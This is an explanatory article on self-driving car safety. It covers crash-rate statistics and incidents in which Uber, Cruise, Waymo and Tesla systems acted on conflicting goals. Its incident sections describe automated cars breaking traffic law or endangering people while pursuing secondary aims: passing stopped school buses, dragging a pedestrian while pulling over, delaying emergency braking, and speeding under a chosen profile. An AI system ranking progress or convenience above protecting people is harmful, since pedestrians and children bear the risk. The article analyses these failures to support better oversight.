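If a car has fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in N miles is e^(−rN). This probability is 5% when rN = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So if a fleet drives N miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about

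r ≤ 3/N

By federal estimates, about 1.2 people died on US roads in 2024 for every 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 50 years to cover that distance. If one fatal crash occurred, the fleet would need about 395 million miles in total. These figures are slightly imprecise because the calculation treats each death as a separate crash, and one crash can kill several people.

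Software updates make this harder. Strictly, the mile count restarts with each new version, so a developer that updates its software every few weeks will never drive 250 million miles on any one version. Adding up miles across versions assumes that no update made the car much more dangerous.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

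| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row implies about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 crashes per million miles, or a seventh of the human rate, so chance alone can't explain the difference. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries here, so the figures include no separate death rate to compare with the national one.

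The rule of three applies to individual cities. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no crash with a serious injury in 67.1 million miles. The upper bound is 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. Atlanta also had none, but in only 8.6 million miles, so the bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo lists both cities as having 100% fewer such crashes, but the Atlanta figure is weak evidence.

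The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same rate as each of those drivers, but counting crashes would make its rate look twice as high as theirs.

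Police never hear about some crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage. On the other hand, it marks a crash as unknown if it hasn't obtained the police report in time, and two more serious crashes would lower the 95% reduction to about 91%.

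The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The summary figures don't separate crashes in which Waymo's car was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle, so we can't tell from them whether unexpected braking contributes to the rear-end crashes.

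Waymo's methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations. But Waymo itself files the crash reports, as the federal regulator requires, and it worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the study of insurance claims, so neither is a fully independent investigation. Analysts also point out that the results may not hold elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cities in the data have little snow, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day.

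The human rates also include impaired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. When it tests collision avoidance, it compares the Waymo Driver with a model of such a person. Britain's draft standard of a careful and competent driver is closer to that model than to the average in the police records, so the 95% reduction doesn't by itself show that Waymo's cars would meet that standard.

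## What incidents on public roads show about the goals that were set

A low crash rate can hide a badly stated goal, because a car can make the same mistake many times without hitting anyone. Between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, 24 times, with no reported collision. Outsiders who want to know why a car made such a mistake depend mostly on crash investigations, recall filings and whatever the company chooses to tell them. These may identify which goals conflicted and which one the car followed.

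### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

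The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, the NTSB's chairman said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, which they called "action suppression", to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The software alerted the operator during that second, but she had been looking at her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, according to the NTSB.

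A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. Suppose the car was already doing 39 mph (17.4 m/s) when the software recognised the emergency, and could brake at 7 m/s² straight away. Immediate braking would have slowed it to about 7 mph by the time it reached her, while braking one second later would have slowed it only to about 36 mph. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the true difference is smaller, but it could still have affected whether she survived.

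The unstable classification wasted even more time. At 39 mph, a car travels almost 100 m in 5.6 seconds, and braking gently at 2 m/s² would have stopped it in 76 m.

The goal of avoiding collisions conflicted with the goal of avoiding unnecessary braking. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Streetsblog (2018), Uber disabled emergency braking to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". Comfort was probably part of the reason, since Uber wanted to carry paying passengers by the end of that year. But unnecessary braking can also cause crashes. Uber's cars had 37 crashes in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two of them.

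Programmers coded the delay, but it is less clear whether the changing classifications came from training or from hand-written code. The delay also relied on the operator to watch the road. The NTSB gave her failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing causes. Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and later removed the delay.

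### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her, then tried to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at 7 mph. California's Department of Motor Vehicles made this public several weeks later and said the manoeuvre had probably worsened her injuries, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023).

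Moving out of traffic after a collision is usually a sensible goal. San Francisco officials had already complained about stalled robotaxis, and Fortune (2023) reproduced a post about six Cruise cars that had stood at an intersection for 20 minutes that January. In this case, the goal of clearing the road conflicted with the goal of staying still while somebody might be under the car.

Cruise said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that its collision detection software could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This describes the mistake but not its cause. When NHTSA closed its own investigation, it recorded that Cruise had also said the mistake could happen when the pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. The choice between pulling over and staying put sounds like a written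 rule, but Cruise doesn't say whether the part of the software that misjudged the collision was coded or learned.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled 950 cars. According to Krisher (2023), the new software makes the cars stay where they are in similar cases. That puts the goals in a better order, but the car still has to recognise such a case, which it failed to do in October.

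### Waymo's more assertive cars

People used to complain that Waymo's cars got stuck for minutes behind badly parked vehicles, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). SFist (2025) reported in June that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. By December they were crossing a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025).

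Waymo confirmed that it had made its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product director, told the newspaper that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because passive cars disrupt traffic. His colleague David Margines argued that assertive cars are also more predictable, since they do what people expect of other drivers. He said the company's data showed that the change had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen that data.

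Katherine Bindley, who wrote the Wall Street Journal article, described other changes in an interview, WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). When a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other driver go first, but it is now more likely to take its turn. People had also seen Waymos change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. A Waymo employee apologised over the car's speaker and promised the company would look into it. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to follow the rules of the road and had not set out to make them bend any.

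Waymo evidently wanted its cars to take their turn at junctions and probably didn't want them to make illegal U-turns, but a car trained to make more progress may do both. The U-turn may instead have happened because the software missed the sign, the map lacked it, or the training data included drivers who ignored such signs. Each of these causes would need a different fix. Waymo hasn't said whether it made the cars more assertive by changing reward weights, training data or written rules, so the origin of this behaviour is unknown.

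### Passing stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off. When the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, it thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, 2025).

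Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). These are the main dates from the filing and from later reports:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. Most cars received it in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case |
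| 17 October | NHTSA opened its investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district had counted 19 violations, and demanded that Waymo stop driving at the start and end of the school day |
| 10 December | Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reached 24 |
| 23 January | The NTSB opened an investigation of its own |
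| 6 November | NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked |

Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the August release, the software sometimes classified a Waymo waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the Waymo drove on to get out of the way.

Suppose the car moves on whenever it estimates at least a 50% chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. For a bus picking up children, the prediction method in the old release estimates this chance at 10%, and the method in the new release estimates it at 60%. The car used to wait and now drives past, although nobody changed either goal.

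Waymo's fix changed the ranking so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a bus. In a rulebook, this would mean swapping the order of two rules. The behaviour came from combining the original priority, which people appear to have designed deliberately, with a prediction method that was probably a trained network, though Waymo doesn't specify this.

### Whether the fixes worked

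The fault described in the filing probably doesn't account for every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, fewer than the 19 violations that Austin alone had counted by 20 November. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said some of the cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A car that doesn't stop at all may have a different fault from one that stops and then moves on.

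Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. According to the school district, Austin ISD (2025), one of the five involved a Waymo that drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of these five cars may not have had it yet.

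That can't explain the violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. By the end of the month, the district's cameras had recorded at least 22 violations, seven of them with children visible, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

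The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the January case. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

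Changing the order of the goals could not have prevented this, because the car was following the right goal based on wrong information. But Waymo also had to decide how much weight to give the worker's answer. It could require the car to stay put whenever its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the worker says. The car would then wait unnecessarily if the cameras were wrong, which is presumably why the car asks a person.

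In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars. The November 2025 fix did not end the problem, since the agency says that "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo finished installing it (quoted in Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

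The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The fault existed for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 25 in the ten months after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

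Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, its later changes may have worked better than its earlier ones, although the period includes the summer school holidays. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

Waymo refused to suspend service during school hours. It argued that the first fix had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard, since Austin recorded more than 7,000 violations by all drivers in the same period. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, replied that about 98% of people who got a ticket did not get another that semester.

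Pickford's comparison is a little unfair, because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, far more than any one person does. Violations per stopped bus would be a fairer measure, but Waymo didn't give that rate in its recall filing. Pickford does have a point about correction, since a ticket may make a person more careful the next day, while Waymo's cars repeat the mistake until engineers find the cause.

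### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that its model predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

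Waymo's comparison concerns what happened after the child appeared. NHTSA is also examining the car's intended speed and other behavior near schools at drop-off time. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at 15 mph within the same distance, since √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked SUV might already have been going that slowly. In that case, the relevant goal is how much progress the car should give up as a precaution, before anything has gone wrong. Waymo hasn't disclosed how its software sets that tradeoff.

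### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla lets its customers choose part of the goal. Full Self-Driving offers several speed profiles, and on 16 October 2025 Tesla added one named "Mad Max". Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than with the "Hurry" profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025). Tesla promoted the profile as ideal for drivers running late, and drivers soon reported that it routinely exceeded speed limits, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025).

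The conflict between making progress on a trip and obeying traffic law is unusually open here, and the benefit to the driver can be small. Driving ten miles at 75 mph instead of 65 mph saves the driver 74 seconds but lengthens the braking distance by a third, which raises the risk for people outside the car as well as for the driver.

Tesla clearly intended the car to go faster, but it hasn't explained how the profile works. The profile might only raise the permitted speed. It might also lower the weight on keeping a distance, and the network could receive that weight as an input, as in reward conditioning. Either change would make the car faster on an empty road, but the second would also make it accept smaller gaps in dense traffic.

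NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the "Mad Max" profile and said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). That is the legal position for a supervised car, but relying on the driver to prevent speeding is odd when the driver has just selected a profile that speeds.

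A week before the profile appeared, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving in the wrong lane, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These reports predate the new profile, so none of them can involve it. The counts date from October 2025, and the total has probably grown, because Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reported in September 2026 that incidents had continued.

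Imitating human drivers could explain rolling stops at stop signs, but it is less likely to explain running red lights, since most drivers stop for those. Tesla's software may have missed the light or followed the one for another lane, but the counts alone aren't enough to confirm either.

In October 2026, NHTSA also began to consider a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which allegedly speed in active school zones. The evidence is three social media videos and four incidents counted by NHTSA, with no reported crashes, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026). The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Tesla can't leave the choice of a robotaxi's speed to a supervising owner.

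Tesla's broader defence is that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving. Senator Edward Markey called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading in a letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### Tracing an act to an objective

Waymo attributed the school bus fault to a feature meant to keep the car out of the bus's way, which few people would guess from a video. Someone watching the car drive past a bus might suppose that the penalty for passing was too small, that the cameras had missed the stop arm, or that the policy had copied some of the thousands of human drivers who do the same. They might also blame the push for assertive driving in the same months.

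Without the company's help, outsiders can seldom trace an incident to the goals programmers set, because developers don't publish their rewards or training data. Even the recall form requires little detail. Cruise wrote "NR" in the field for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left that field blank but described the cause elsewhere on the form. Regulators can demand more, but much of what they receive stays confidential.

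The known cases are also a biased sample. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it catches violations that a district without cameras would miss. Austin's higher count doesn't mean Waymo's software drives worse there than in Atlanta.

A company could settle many of these questions by replaying the incident in its simulator with one thing changed, such as the weight on progress or the prediction method. If the car then waits for the bus, whatever was changed is at least part of the cause. Publishing such tests would reveal much less than publishing the whole reward function.

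### The harm that cautious cars do

Waymo's argument for assertive driving should be taken seriously, because a car that waits too readily can also hurt people. In March 2026, a driverless car was in the way of an ambulance at a shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove it into a car park within a minute and a half of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Even a delay that short can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding, though Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a group that campaigns for safer transport, pointed out that four years earlier no system existed for an officer to move the car.

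Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers do, so the company's figures don't suggest that cautious braking has made such crashes more common.

The argument is strongest where waiting achieves little and the car can check that the way is clear, such as when it takes its turn at a four-way stop or passes a parked van while the oncoming lane is empty. The argument is much weaker at a school bus, where the wait is short and a child may step out from outside the sensors' view.

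Uber's delay, Cruise's pull-over and Waymo's priority-vehicle features were all meant to make the cars less of a nuisance to others. These aims were reasonable, but each caused trouble because it could override caution when somebody was in front of the car, under it or about to cross. Developers can keep such goals but rank them below protecting people, and list the scenes in which the car must stay still even though it is blocking someone. They need to test those scenes after every software release, even if it changes only how the car predicts what others will do.
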